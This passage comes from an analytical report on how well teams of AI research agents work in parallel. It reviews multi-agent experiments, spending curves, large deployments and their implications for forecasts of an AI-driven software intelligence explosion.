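The 72 hours also come from a simulation. The agent ran about 90 experiments an hour, compared with about ten on one GPU, and the simulated speed-up is the same ratio. This suggests that the simulation assumed one GPU would run the same experiments one after another. An agent with one GPU could have used each result to choose the next experiment, and might have needed fewer. The developers, however, argue that testing many combinations at once helped the agent avoid dead ends. For example, it tried six model widths in one batch and immediately saw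 that wider models did better. Only a real run on one GPU could show which effect is larger.

Some of the improvement came from faster hardware. Three of the GPUs were a newer type that completed more training steps in five minutes, which lowered the error by about 0.005 for the same code. The error fell by only another 0.007 after the first 200 or so experiments, so the newer GPUs could account for most of that later improvement.

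At ten experiments an hour each, sixteen GPUs should have run 160 an hour, but the agent ran only 90. It had to plan and submit every experiment itself, and the GPUs may have sat idle while it did so. If so, the speed-up fell short because there were too few researchers, which is the opposite of what causes a parallelism penalty.

### Three agents and one GPU

Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, also used autoresearch but gave every team the same single GPU. They compared three arrangements:

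- One agent proposed and tested one change in each round.
- Three agents each proposed a change, the GPU tested the changes one after another, and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones.
- Three specialists took turns editing the same code, and the GPU tested the result once.

With five-minute training runs, the three separate agents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists found three. The separate agents often repeated the same kind of change, such as narrowing one part of the network a little further each time. The specialists made more varied changes, but their combined edits were more likely to contain errors.

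These results don't give an exponent, because Shen and colleagues compared progress by round. A round with three separate agents could include four training runs, or 20 minutes of training instead of five. They also excluded the agents' thinking time from the training budget, even though thinking in parallel is one of the main ways extra agents can save time when there is only one GPU.

That saving would be small on autoresearch. In SkyPilot's account, each experiment took about five minutes of training and one minute of setup and thinking. If extra agents eliminated that minute, one GPU could run 12 experiments an hour instead of ten. With 16 agents, this gives an exponent of at most ln 1.2 / ln 16 = 0.07, unless the larger team also chose better experiments. The measured p on this task could therefore be close to zero even if the agents never duplicated each other's work.

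Experiments at companies can take much longer. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, used AI agents to improve Amazon's book recommendations. They did not vary the number of agents, but one of their systems needed 9 to 19 hours per experiment. Twenty improvements that each depended on the last would take 7.5 to 16 days, however many agents worked on them. With five-minute runs, the same sequence would take 100 minutes. Exponents from small, quick tasks may therefore be too high for research that depends on long training runs.

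Chandran and colleagues also found that a lone research agent repeated its own failures. At least six times, it tried training for 100 passes through the data, although its instructions recorded that this did not work. Since a lone agent can also waste experiments on repetition, counting a team's repeated experiments overstates how much repetition parallel work causes.

### Three laboratories working on the same problem

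In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) tested whether AI laboratories make more progress when they can read each other's papers. Each laboratory was a group of agents with roles such as doctoral student and engineer. The laboratories looked for prompting methods that would help OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solve more of the 500 problems in a mathematics test. The model initially solved 70.2 per cent. One laboratory raised this to 78.2 per cent, and three laboratories that shared their papers raised it to about 79.8 per cent.

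The three laboratories made faster progress but used more computing power. The final scores are not enough to estimate an exponent, and they differ by only eight problems out of 500, or 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of about 79 per cent on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, slightly more than that difference. Three laboratories also had more chances of a lucky score.

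### How much the scaffold changes

Teams of the same size can make very different progress depending on how the scaffold divides their work. *Stateless Language Agents* tested this by continuing unfinished runs with and without the adviser's assignments. It ran each test three times, giving each team three workers and another 100 million tokens. Without the assignments, average progress on the kernel task was 10 per cent lower from one starting point and 46 per cent lower from another. On libexpat, the XML library, it was 84 and 52 per cent lower.

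In one round on libexpat, the adviser suggested three different tasks, but the scaffold did not pass them to the workers. All three workers then added the same feature for decoding text, and none improved the score. The same overlap occurred in both repeat runs. If the workers overlapped like this in every round, a team of three would make no more progress than one agent, and the local exponent would be zero. At an exponent of 0.7, three workers should progress 2.2 times as fast as one, so losing about half their progress would cancel the benefit of the two extra workers.

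Giving workers more information can make them less productive. When every worker on the kernel task could read the full history and see everyone else's current code, the team's final kernel took 1,336 cycles instead of 1,112. This was a single run, but teams with this access also did worse in shorter tests. After 100 million tokens the disadvantage was only 5 to 11 cycles, so a short experiment could easily miss most of it.

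The differences between complete systems are larger still. On the kernel task, the system with an adviser needed 68 million tokens to match the average final result of its strongest rival, which needed 986 million. If time fell in proportion to tokens, that would be a 14.5-fold speed-up. With an exponent of 0.70, a company would need about 46 times as many workers to get the same speed-up from team size alone. But the advantage depends heavily on the task. The same system needed only 10 per cent fewer tokens than its strongest rival to rewrite Git, and over three times as many on one GPU kernel.

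*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising four research agents working on GPU kernels. The agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared findings and had different areas of expertise. The table shows the finished kernels' run times in milliseconds for the three problems that both models solved under every arrangement.

| Model and problem | Independent | Sharing | Sharing and different expertise |
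|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first problem | 5.20 | 4.73 | 4.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, second problem | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, third problem | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first problem | 11.94 | 15.63 | 10.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, second problem | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, third problem | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

Sharing alone helped Astra each time but made Luna's results worse on two problems. Adding different expertise gave the fastest kernel in every case, including a fourth problem that only Astra solved. These kernels' running times were 2 to 28 per cent shorter than those from independent work. Zhou and colleagues do not report variation between repeated runs, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful.

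They also compared their system with a single agent on four AI research problems, giving every agent two hours. The team did better on all four. For instance, with Astra it reduced a language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 377 to 341 by choosing better training data. But the team also used more total computing power and a different scaffold, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having more agents.

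All these scaffold comparisons used one team size, so they cannot show whether better coordination brings a one-off gain or a higher exponent.

### The implied exponents

The table includes AIRA_2, the earlier experiment with machine learning competitions. "None" means that the published results do not support a calculation.

| Study | Number of agents | Implied exponent | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
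| *Stateless Language Agents*, kernel | 1–15 | 0.70 | Measures time to use up a token budget |
| *Stateless Language Agents*, programming | 1–15 | 0.73 | Teams finished with very different scores |
| *ENPIRE*, pushing a block | 1–8 | 0.44 | Approximate times, narrow range of sizes |
| *ENPIRE*, inserting pins | 1–8 | 0.39 | Approximate times, narrow range of sizes |
| AIRA_2 | 1–8 | 0.9–1.2 | Single agent may have stalled |
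| Deng and colleagues | 1 and 5 | 1.1 | Compares one long search with several short ones |
| *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* | 1 and 4 | None; 0.3–0.5 from gains after a restart | No elapsed times, different starting scores |
| SkyPilot | 1, with 1 or 16 GPUs | 0.79, for GPUs only | Simulated baseline, number of agents never changed |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 and 3 | None | Counts rounds and excludes thinking time |
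| Schmidgall and Moor | 1 and 3 laboratories | None | Final scores too close to distinguish |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 | None | Compares scaffolds at one team size |

The exponents in the table estimate different quantities, because equipment grew with the team in *ENPIRE* and AIRA_2 but hardly mattered in *Stateless Language Agents*. None of these experiments measures how quickly larger teams reach a target when experiment compute is scarce, as it would be in a software intelligence explosion.

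## Evidence from spending curves, record histories and large deployments

In some of the longest and most expensive AI research runs, nobody varied the number of agents on purpose. These runs show how one agent's gains shrink as it spends more and how often separate agents find the same improvements. The largest also show that thousands of agents can work on one problem, but none of these runs gives a value for λ.

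### What an agent achieves for its money

In July 2026, METR proposed judging research agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR measured this horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun with six AI models. Each run used a single agent with 32 GPUs, lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, mostly for experiments.

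All six agents started from a record set in March 2026. METR had first tried starting from a November 2024 record, but the models had already learned some of the later improvements.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8 per cent improvement. METR also had an AI judge estimate the effort behind the other records, and settled on about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent of improvement.

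GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR tested them again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. By comparison, METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent more efficient.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1 per cent, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR counted the agents' GPU costs but not the contributors', which were small.

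### Why running an agent twice need not double the gain

If $1,000 spent on an agent buys more progress than $1,000 spent on people, a company might expect a second $1,000 to buy as much again. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but agents can reach only those below a certain height. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples still on the tree is

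h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the share within the agents' reach, which Cunningham and Shetty call λ, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find unpicked apples.

Suppose agents can find 40 per cent of the possible improvements, and for each $1,000 spent they find half of those they have left to find. People can find all the improvements, but for each $1,000 spent they find only a tenth of those that remain.

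| Spending | Share found by one agent | Share found by people |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 30% | 19% |
| $4,000 | 37.5% | 34% |
| $8,000 | 39.8% | 57% |

The agent's expenditure horizon in this example is about $4,600. The second $1,000 of spending produces half as much improvement as the first, because the agent has already made the easiest improvements.

This flattening is separate from the parallelism penalty, because a single agent faces it too when its budget doubles. Suppose two agents spend $1,000 each at the same time. If their discoveries are independent, together they find 30 per cent of the improvements, as many as one agent would find with $2,000. If they always find the same things, they find only 20 per cent. The parallelism penalty is the shortfall from 30 per cent, while the gap between 30 and 40 per cent comes from the flattening.

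An observer who compared only final scores could easily see a parallelism penalty where none exists. Going from one independent agent to two raises the score from 20 to 30 per cent, an apparent exponent of ln(30/20) / ln 2 = 0.58. The next doubling gives 0.32. These numbers look like a large and worsening penalty, but the true exponent is 1, because two independent agents take half as long as one to reach any target they can reach. Measuring time to target avoids the mistake, provided the agents can reach the target and people don't help.

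METR's spending curves come from single agents, so their flattening is not evidence about λ. The apple-picking model may exaggerate how abruptly agents get stuck, since the newer AI models in METR's test gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, well into the thousands of dollars. Cunningham and Shetty assume that agents search at random and that human discoveries never open up new opportunities for them.

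If the model is broadly right, though, a company could reach a point where extra copies add almost nothing because the current AI model has run out of improvements it can find. This would look like Trammell's limit on usable researchers, but better coordination wouldn't help. The company would need a more capable AI model, and Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of AI models to bring a jump in progress that soon fades.

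METR's data on people also suggest that idea difficulty, β, was close to zero as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, because the labour needed for a 1 per cent improvement hardly changed. If β is zero, the number of doublings in a fixed period is proportional to effective research input, so Trammell's fixed-time experiment could measure the exponent from final scores alone. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay so stable over a wider range, and the estimate of β depends partly on the AI judge's guesses about how long people worked.

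### Could people have found the speedrun's improvements at once?

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell suggests using the speedrun's history to study parallel research. Some improvements may be separable, meaning each works just as well without the others, so different people could have found them at the same time. Others may work only once an earlier improvement is in place, and people probably had to find those in sequence.

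For example, suppose two changes each cut training time by 10 per cent when applied alone. If they are separable, they should cut it by 19 per cent together. A combined cut of 30 per cent would mean that they reinforce each other, and a combined cut of 10 per cent would mean that they are redundant. Repeating this test for many improvements would show the longest chain in which each step depends on the last. If that chain contained 20 of 77 records, and every record took equally long to find, an unlimited number of contributors could have finished at most 3.9 times as fast as people working through the records one by one.

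Apparently nobody has yet run this test on the speedrun. Over the first 77 records, 36 contributors cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In an April 2026 note, METR classified these records by how obvious each idea was and where it came from, but did not test whether later records depended on earlier ones.

Techniques imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. Contributors could probably have added many of the imported techniques at once, because they already existed. One early record combined several known techniques and made training 32 per cent faster. But some improvements depended on earlier ones. Muon, an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training), appeared in the third record. Researchers have since proposed several variants of its update step,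 which they could hardly have done before Muon existed.

The records also leave out failures. If someone tried an idea too early, dropped it and saw it succeed months later, that would be good evidence of dependence, but only the success would appear in the history.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a partial version of the test. The company had two agents, Codex and Claude Code, work for about two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. To simplify their programs, the agents removed one component at a time and checked whether the result got worse. In the most thorough round, removing harmful components and adjusting some settings reduced the count by about 20 steps. Removing a component shows whether it still helps in the finished program, but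 not whether it would have helped at the start.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers a larger set of runs and gives clearer examples of improvements that affect each other. Claude Opus 5 set a record by changing a setting it had already tuned, and the new value worked because the rest of the program had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of its previous record-setting program after a new technique made them useless. Claude Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together.

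Pairs of improvements that depend on each other don't always force agents to work in sequence. With 50 possible changes there are 1,225 pairs, and a company with enough GPUs could test all of them at once. Testing every group of three would take 19,600 tests. So dependence between improvements limits parallel work partly because testing combinations takes so much experiment compute.

Testing every pair of the 77 speedrun records on the original program would take 2,926 training runs. At 45 minutes each on eight GPUs, that is about 17,600 GPU-hours, not much more than the 14,000 that Prime Intellect's two agents used. Repeating runs to reduce noise would multiply the GPU-hours, and some later records change code that didn't exist at the start. But testing just the 20 largest improvements would show whether the history contains long chains.

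### How often separate runs find the same improvements

The August runs are also relevant to duplication. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts at the same version of the speedrun with 18 models. Each agent had eight GPUs and no internet access, and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps. The best run, by Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days.

According to Prime Intellect, almost every model found the same winning ideas, all of them similar to techniques in published research. The models differed in how carefully they tested ideas and interpreted noisy results. The agents had probably learned about many of the same techniques in training, which may explain the overlap in ideas. It can't be due to agents looking up the same web pages during the runs.

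Prime Intellect doesn't report how many runs found each improvement, and a team's gain from parallel runs depends heavily on those numbers. Suppose there are 20 improvements to find, and a run has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of the first ten and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the others. One run finds 10 improvements on average. Ten separate runs together find 16.5 on average, only about two thirds more.

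Parallel work can be useful even if the agents' findings overlap completely by the end of a run. If one agent finds improvement A on Monday and B on Tuesday, while another finds B on Monday and A on Tuesday, both end up with the same list, but by sharing results they could have had both improvements on Monday. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, both agents tried two closely related variants of Muon. Codex took about 74 hours to get from the first to the second, longer than Claude did, so sharing results could have saved it time.

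The traces of the August runs are public, so researchers could list when each run first confirmed each improvement. They could then draw random groups of runs and calculate how soon a group that pooled its discoveries would have had them all. This would cost far less than new experiments, but it would not measure the effects of agents reading each other's work.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the exponent for a team that only keeps its best run. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model and setup were about 54 steps apart. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs would be about 74 steps ahead of the average. The best Opus 5 run improved by about 66 steps a day after its first day, so this lead equals 1.1 days of work. Ten agents would therefore do in one day what one agent does in 2.1 days, which gives an exponent of ln 2.1 / ln 10 = 0.33.

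The same calculation gives 0.48 for Fable 5 and 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol, because their best runs improved more slowly and would have taken longer to make up a 74-step lead. These estimates are rough, since the calculation uses the same spread for every model and assumes that a typical run improves as fast as the best one. Each agent also had its own GPUs, so the estimates apply to teams whose experiment compute grows with their size.

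### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team so far worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They proved that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof took about 88 hours, and checking it by computer took another 17.

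The result shows that so many agents can work together without interfering with each other so much that they make no progress. But the speed-up is unknown, because nobody gave the problem to a smaller team with the same model and instructions. The table shows how long smaller teams would have needed under different values of λ, assuming that all 10,000 agents worked throughout and that the exponent is constant.

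| λ | One agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 years | 1 year | 88 hours |
| 0.6 | 2.5 years | 58 days | 88 hours |
| 0.3 | 58 days | 15 days | 88 hours |

OpenAI also had a smaller team of nearly 100 agents work on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The team found a similar breakdown in about 50 hours. Comparing this time with the Navier–Stokes time doesn't help estimate λ, because any value of λ fits if Navier–Stokes was hard enough. At λ = 0.6, the times would mean that one agent would need 28 times as long for Navier–Stokes as for Euler, and at λ = 1, 176 times as long.

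OpenAI also gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution, switched them to a better version of the model partway through, and added agents from other problems. It added those agents because the Euler result had made Navier–Stokes look promising, so team size partly reflected how well the research was going. People also had Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group, then passed them to the other groups.

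The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Writing messages was therefore probably a small part of their work, although many agents may have read each one. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison used public prices for GPT-6 Astra to calculate a cost of $15 million for all the problems OpenAI tried, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. A company that cares mainly about finishing quickly may still use a large team when the parallelism penalty makes it inefficient.

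Anthropic used about 950 agents to search DNA databases for 21 hours. The agents found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Scientists gave only high-level direction, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that the agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences, which works out at about ten an hour for each agent. A list of sequences is easy to divide, so the exponent for this part of the work could be close to 1. Researchers then tested the finding in a laboratory, and more agents would not have sped up those tests.

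A smaller project shows how published totals can hide the team size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that parallel agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Two people had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But 800 hours could mean eight agents working for 100 hours each or 80 working for ten, and only the elapsed time would show how much the company gained from running them in parallel.

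### A whole company

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the combined effect of AI on Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

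Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. Better software is only one source of better models, so a doubling requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the contribution of labour must grow by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner.

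Cotra stresses that this means researchers who work ten times as fast, not teams ten times as large. Achieving the same effect with parallel researchers would take about 18 for each original researcher at λ = 0.8 and 316 at λ = 0.4. If Anthropic were running 100 agents per researcher, each as fast and as capable as a person, a tenfold gain would imply λ = ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5. The tenfold figure fits any of these values of λ unless we know the number of agents and can adjust for their speed and quality.

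Cotra also doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people, which is an argument for a limit like Trammell's. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's models improved throughout the period, and better agents could have hidden a growing penalty on adding more of them.

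### Records that would help

METR examined data on Anthropic's staff and computing power, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outside researcher would mainly need to know how many agents ran at once each month, which model they used and how much experiment compute they had. Data on short-term changes would be especially useful, such as a week in which a chip shortage halved the number of agents but left everything else the same.

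OpenAI may already have the data for a better comparison. It divided its agents into groups of different sizes, and several groups worked on the same problem. If OpenAI recorded each group's size and when the group first proved each important intermediate result, those records could show whether larger groups progressed faster. OpenAI would have to leave out groups that it enlarged because they were doing well, and results that groups received from each other.

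The computer-checked proof could also help with Trammell's question about separable improvements. Such a proof lists exactly which results depend on which others, so researchers could find its longest chain of dependencies much more easily than in the speedrun's code. They would also need the agents' logs, because the finished proof would not show how long each step took to discover or how many agents worked on approaches that failed.

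## Carrying a measured exponent into a forecast

A forecaster who had a measured λ for AI copies would still have to decide which of the forecast's other parameters should change with it. They would also have to decide how far to trust a measurement from at most a few hundred agents on a small task when the forecast is about millions of agents developing a leading AI model.

### What a new λ does to the returns

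Forethought's medians are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and r = 1.2, which together imply β = 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.25. Suppose β is a property of the research problem, and so the same for people and AI systems, while AI copies have a λ of their own. The returns to software research then become

r = λ × 0.5 / 0.25 = 2λ

Progress keeps accelerating after automation if λ for AI copies is above 0.5, and slows down if it is below. A measured λ of 0.4 would lower r to 0.8, and a λ of 0.8 would raise it to 1.6.

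Forethought's simulation draws p and r independently, so changing λ changes β but not r. The table compares the two treatments by the time software takes to double 30 times, a billionfold improvement. The calculations use an assumed eightfold initial speed-up at λ = 0.6, adjust this speed-up for other values of λ using Forethought's example of 30 copies at 30 times human speed, and keep r constant throughout.

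| λ for AI copies | r if β stays at 0.25 | Months for 30 doublings | β if r stays at 1.2 | Months for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 27 | 0.17 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 13 | 0.21 | 9.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 4.4 |

Doubling λ from 0.4 to 0.8 makes the explosion about ten times as fast if β is fixed, but less than three times as fast if r is fixed. The break-even point at 0.5 matters less in the short run, because the slowdown takes time to outweigh the initial speed-up. With β fixed, the first ten doublings would take about six months at λ = 0.4 and about three months at λ = 0.6.

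These figures only illustrate the calculation. The medians are partly guesses, and nobody has measured a β of 0.25. It is the value that makes the other three figures consistent.

### Which parameter should change

Forethought lets β change with λ because its best evidence concerns r. If that evidence implies that r is 2, a forecaster who raises p from 0.2 to 0.4 must also raise β from 0.1 to 0.2 to keep the model consistent with the historical record. Forethought calls this choice tentative and acknowledges that a more sophisticated method is possible.

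The defence works when the new information is about the people who produced that record. If economists discovered that λ for human researchers had been 0.4 all along, β would have to be 0.17 and r would stay at 1.2. An experiment on AI copies changes r instead. If the labour share is the same for people and AI copies, the returns after automation are

r for AI = r from human history × (λ for AI / λ for people)

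The forecast therefore depends on how λ for AI copies compares with λ for people. A λ of 0.4 for AI copies gives r = 0.8 if the human value is 0.6, but r = 1.2 if the human value is also 0.4. Since the human value is a guess, the most useful experiment would include human teams working on the same task.

If an experiment had no human teams, a forecaster can get some guidance from the causes of the penalty. If agents lost time mainly waiting for training runs, human teams would have had to wait too, so both values of λ would be lower than forecasters had assumed and r would hardly change. If agents lost time because copies of one model kept having the same ideas, only the AI value would be lower, and r would fall with it. Most experiments will show some of each, so a forecaster should treat the two values as related but not identical.

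Taking β from one source and λ from another can produce a meaningless forecast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, fitted the law of motion to three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average the results to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives r = 1.39 when compute is ignored. A λ above 1 would mean the opposite of crowding, and the odd value probably arises because growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. A forecaster who replaced 1.40 with a measured 0.6 and kept β at 1.01 would get r = 0.59 and conclude that progress must slow down, even if AI copies worked in parallel exactly as well as people.

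Keeping the ratio r fixed avoids this mistake, but λ still affects how quickly progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. With λ = 0.6 and the same r of 1.39, β would be 0.43 and reaching that speed would take about three years.

The formula r = 2λ also exaggerates the effect of a new λ, because Forethought measures software in equivalent parallel copies. Suppose an improvement makes each AI researcher better and raises the pace of research by 23 per cent. That is worth one doubling of the number of copies at λ = 0.6, but one and a half doublings at λ = 0.4, because each extra copy helps less. A lower λ therefore doesn't reduce the value of gains in quality, and r falls by the full amount only if all software progress goes into running more copies.

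### From hundreds of agents to millions

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI agents wrote about 500,000 tokens in tests on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers today.

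An experiment with 1 to 256 agents covers eight doublings of team size, and going from 256 to 20 million agents takes another 16. If the exponent were 0.6 in the experiment but averaged 0.5 over those 16 doublings, a forecast that used 0.6 throughout would overstate effective labour threefold. Ho and Whitfill object to any such extrapolation because economists designed the law of motion for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues give the same warning about their own calculation.

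The gap may be smaller than these totals suggest. Part of the 20 million could come from faster thinking, and a company would not put every agent on one problem. If the agents think 50 times as fast as people, 20 million researcher-equivalents amount to 400,000 copies. Dividing them among 1,000 separate problems gives 400 agents per problem, not far above the largest team in such an experiment. This works only if the problems are separate and the thousandth is nearly as worthwhile as the first. A forecaster therefore needs an estimate of how many problems a company can usefully work on at once, as well as the exponent for each.

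### From small tasks to frontier development

The tasks in experiments also differ from frontier model development. The last column of the table shows how each difference is likely to affect an exponent measured on a small task when a forecaster applies it to frontier model development.

| | Small task | Frontier development | Exponent from the small task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Minutes | Up to months | Too high |
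| Experiment compute | Little needed, or one GPU per agent | Shared and scarce | Too high, if used as p |
| Judging results | One cheap automatic score | Many goals, some hard to score | Too high |
| Combining changes | A few, tested quickly | A great many, in one expensive model | Too high |
| Directions to explore | One codebase and one goal | Data, architecture, training, running costs and more | Too low |

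**Long training runs.** Suppose a new model takes 90 days of research followed by a 90-day training run, and a company increases its agents from 16 to 256. With an exponent of 0.6, the research would shrink to 17 days. The training run would still take 90 days, so the whole cycle would be only 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.19. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can last three months or more. They suggest that a company could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training more efficiently, but they found no direct evidence of how much delay these methods could avoid.

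Forethought tested a version of its forecast in which part of each gain in software goes into shortening training runs. If software had to double five times before the pace of progress doubled in the original version, it has to double six times in this one. The results hardly changed. The chance of fitting at least ten years of progress into one was 19 per cent with this adjustment and 17 per cent without it. However, this version assumes that training can always become shorter as progress speeds up. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the time from one AI system to its successor probably has a lower limit. Acceleration would probably end at that limit, however well AI copies worked in parallel.

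In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), most of the five researchers behind its survey saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint on the gains from a 900-fold increase in thinking work. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. They thought small experiments would benefit more than large ones, because most of the work in a small experiment is often writing the code. An agent experiment built on small tests that need little compute will therefore give labour too much weight. Its p would be too high for frontier development even if λ were the same in both.

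Small tests also miss improvements that work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check.

Improvements found on a small task may fail in a large model. If every team loses the same share of its improvements, the exponent doesn't change. But if a larger share of larger teams' improvements work only on the small task, the measured exponent is too high. An experimenter could check this by testing the improvements from each team size on a model ten times as large.

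A team gains from trying many ideas only if it can tell which ones worked. On the speedrun, the clock does this automatically. A company also wants its model to be reliable, safe and useful on tasks that nobody has turned into a test. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, than with designing new architectures. Burtsev notes that human review, experiment capacity and secure places to run code can all become bottlenecks as research speeds up, so a smaller share of each gain may reach the next model. If reviewers can assess 100 proposed changes a day and the agents already produce 100 good ones, adding agents helps only if they produce better ones.

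Separate groups can work on data and architecture without editing each other's code, but their changes eventually go into the same model. Changes that help individually may cancel out or cause new faults when combined, and finding this out takes large training runs. A small task includes some of this work but requires far less compute.

A team of 256 agents may run out of useful changes to make to one small program. Frontier development offers many more, and agents working on different parts of it would repeat each other's work less. In this respect, the penalty measured on a small task is too high for frontier development, especially for large teams.

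These corrections are more clearly downward for p than for λ. Scarce compute lowers p whatever the agents do, and only better experiments or more chips can offset this. For λ, the benefit of having more directions could outweigh the work of combining the results, and no experiment so far lets us compare the two.

### Weighing an experiment against a prior

Suppose a forecaster initially estimates λ at 0.6 among AI copies at the scale of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An experiment with up to 256 agents then gives 0.45, with a 95 per cent margin of error of ±0.07. The standard way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance.

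| Treatment of the experiment | Combined λ | Chance that λ is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.60 | 75% |
| Taken at face value | 0.46 | 11% |
| Extra standard deviation of 0.15 for differences in task and scale | 0.53 | 60% |

If β is fixed at 0.25, the last column is also the chance that progress accelerates. Treating the experiment's margin of error as the full uncertainty would make acceleration look unlikely, even though that margin covers only random variation between runs. The extra 0.15 is a judgement, but it is reasonable because the exponents implied by existing experiments already range from about 0.4 to 0.7 for teams of at most 15. A forecaster who thinks small tasks give values that are too high should also lower the 0.45 before combining it with the prior.

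More runs on the same task would hardly help. Even a perfect measurement of 0.45 would leave the combined estimate at about 0.53, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the task and the research being forecast. Repeating the experiment on tasks with training runs of five minutes, an hour and a day would help more. If the exponent fell steadily as the runs got longer, the forecaster could extend that trend instead of guessing at a correction.

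The forecast should also let λ change with team size. Suppose λ is 0.6 at 100 agents and falls by 0.05 with every tenfold increase. Going from 1,000 agents to a million would then multiply effective labour by 27, compared with 63 if λ stayed at 0.6. Since λ would reach 0.5 at 10,000 agents, with β = 0.25 progress would accelerate until the company was running that many agents, then slow down.

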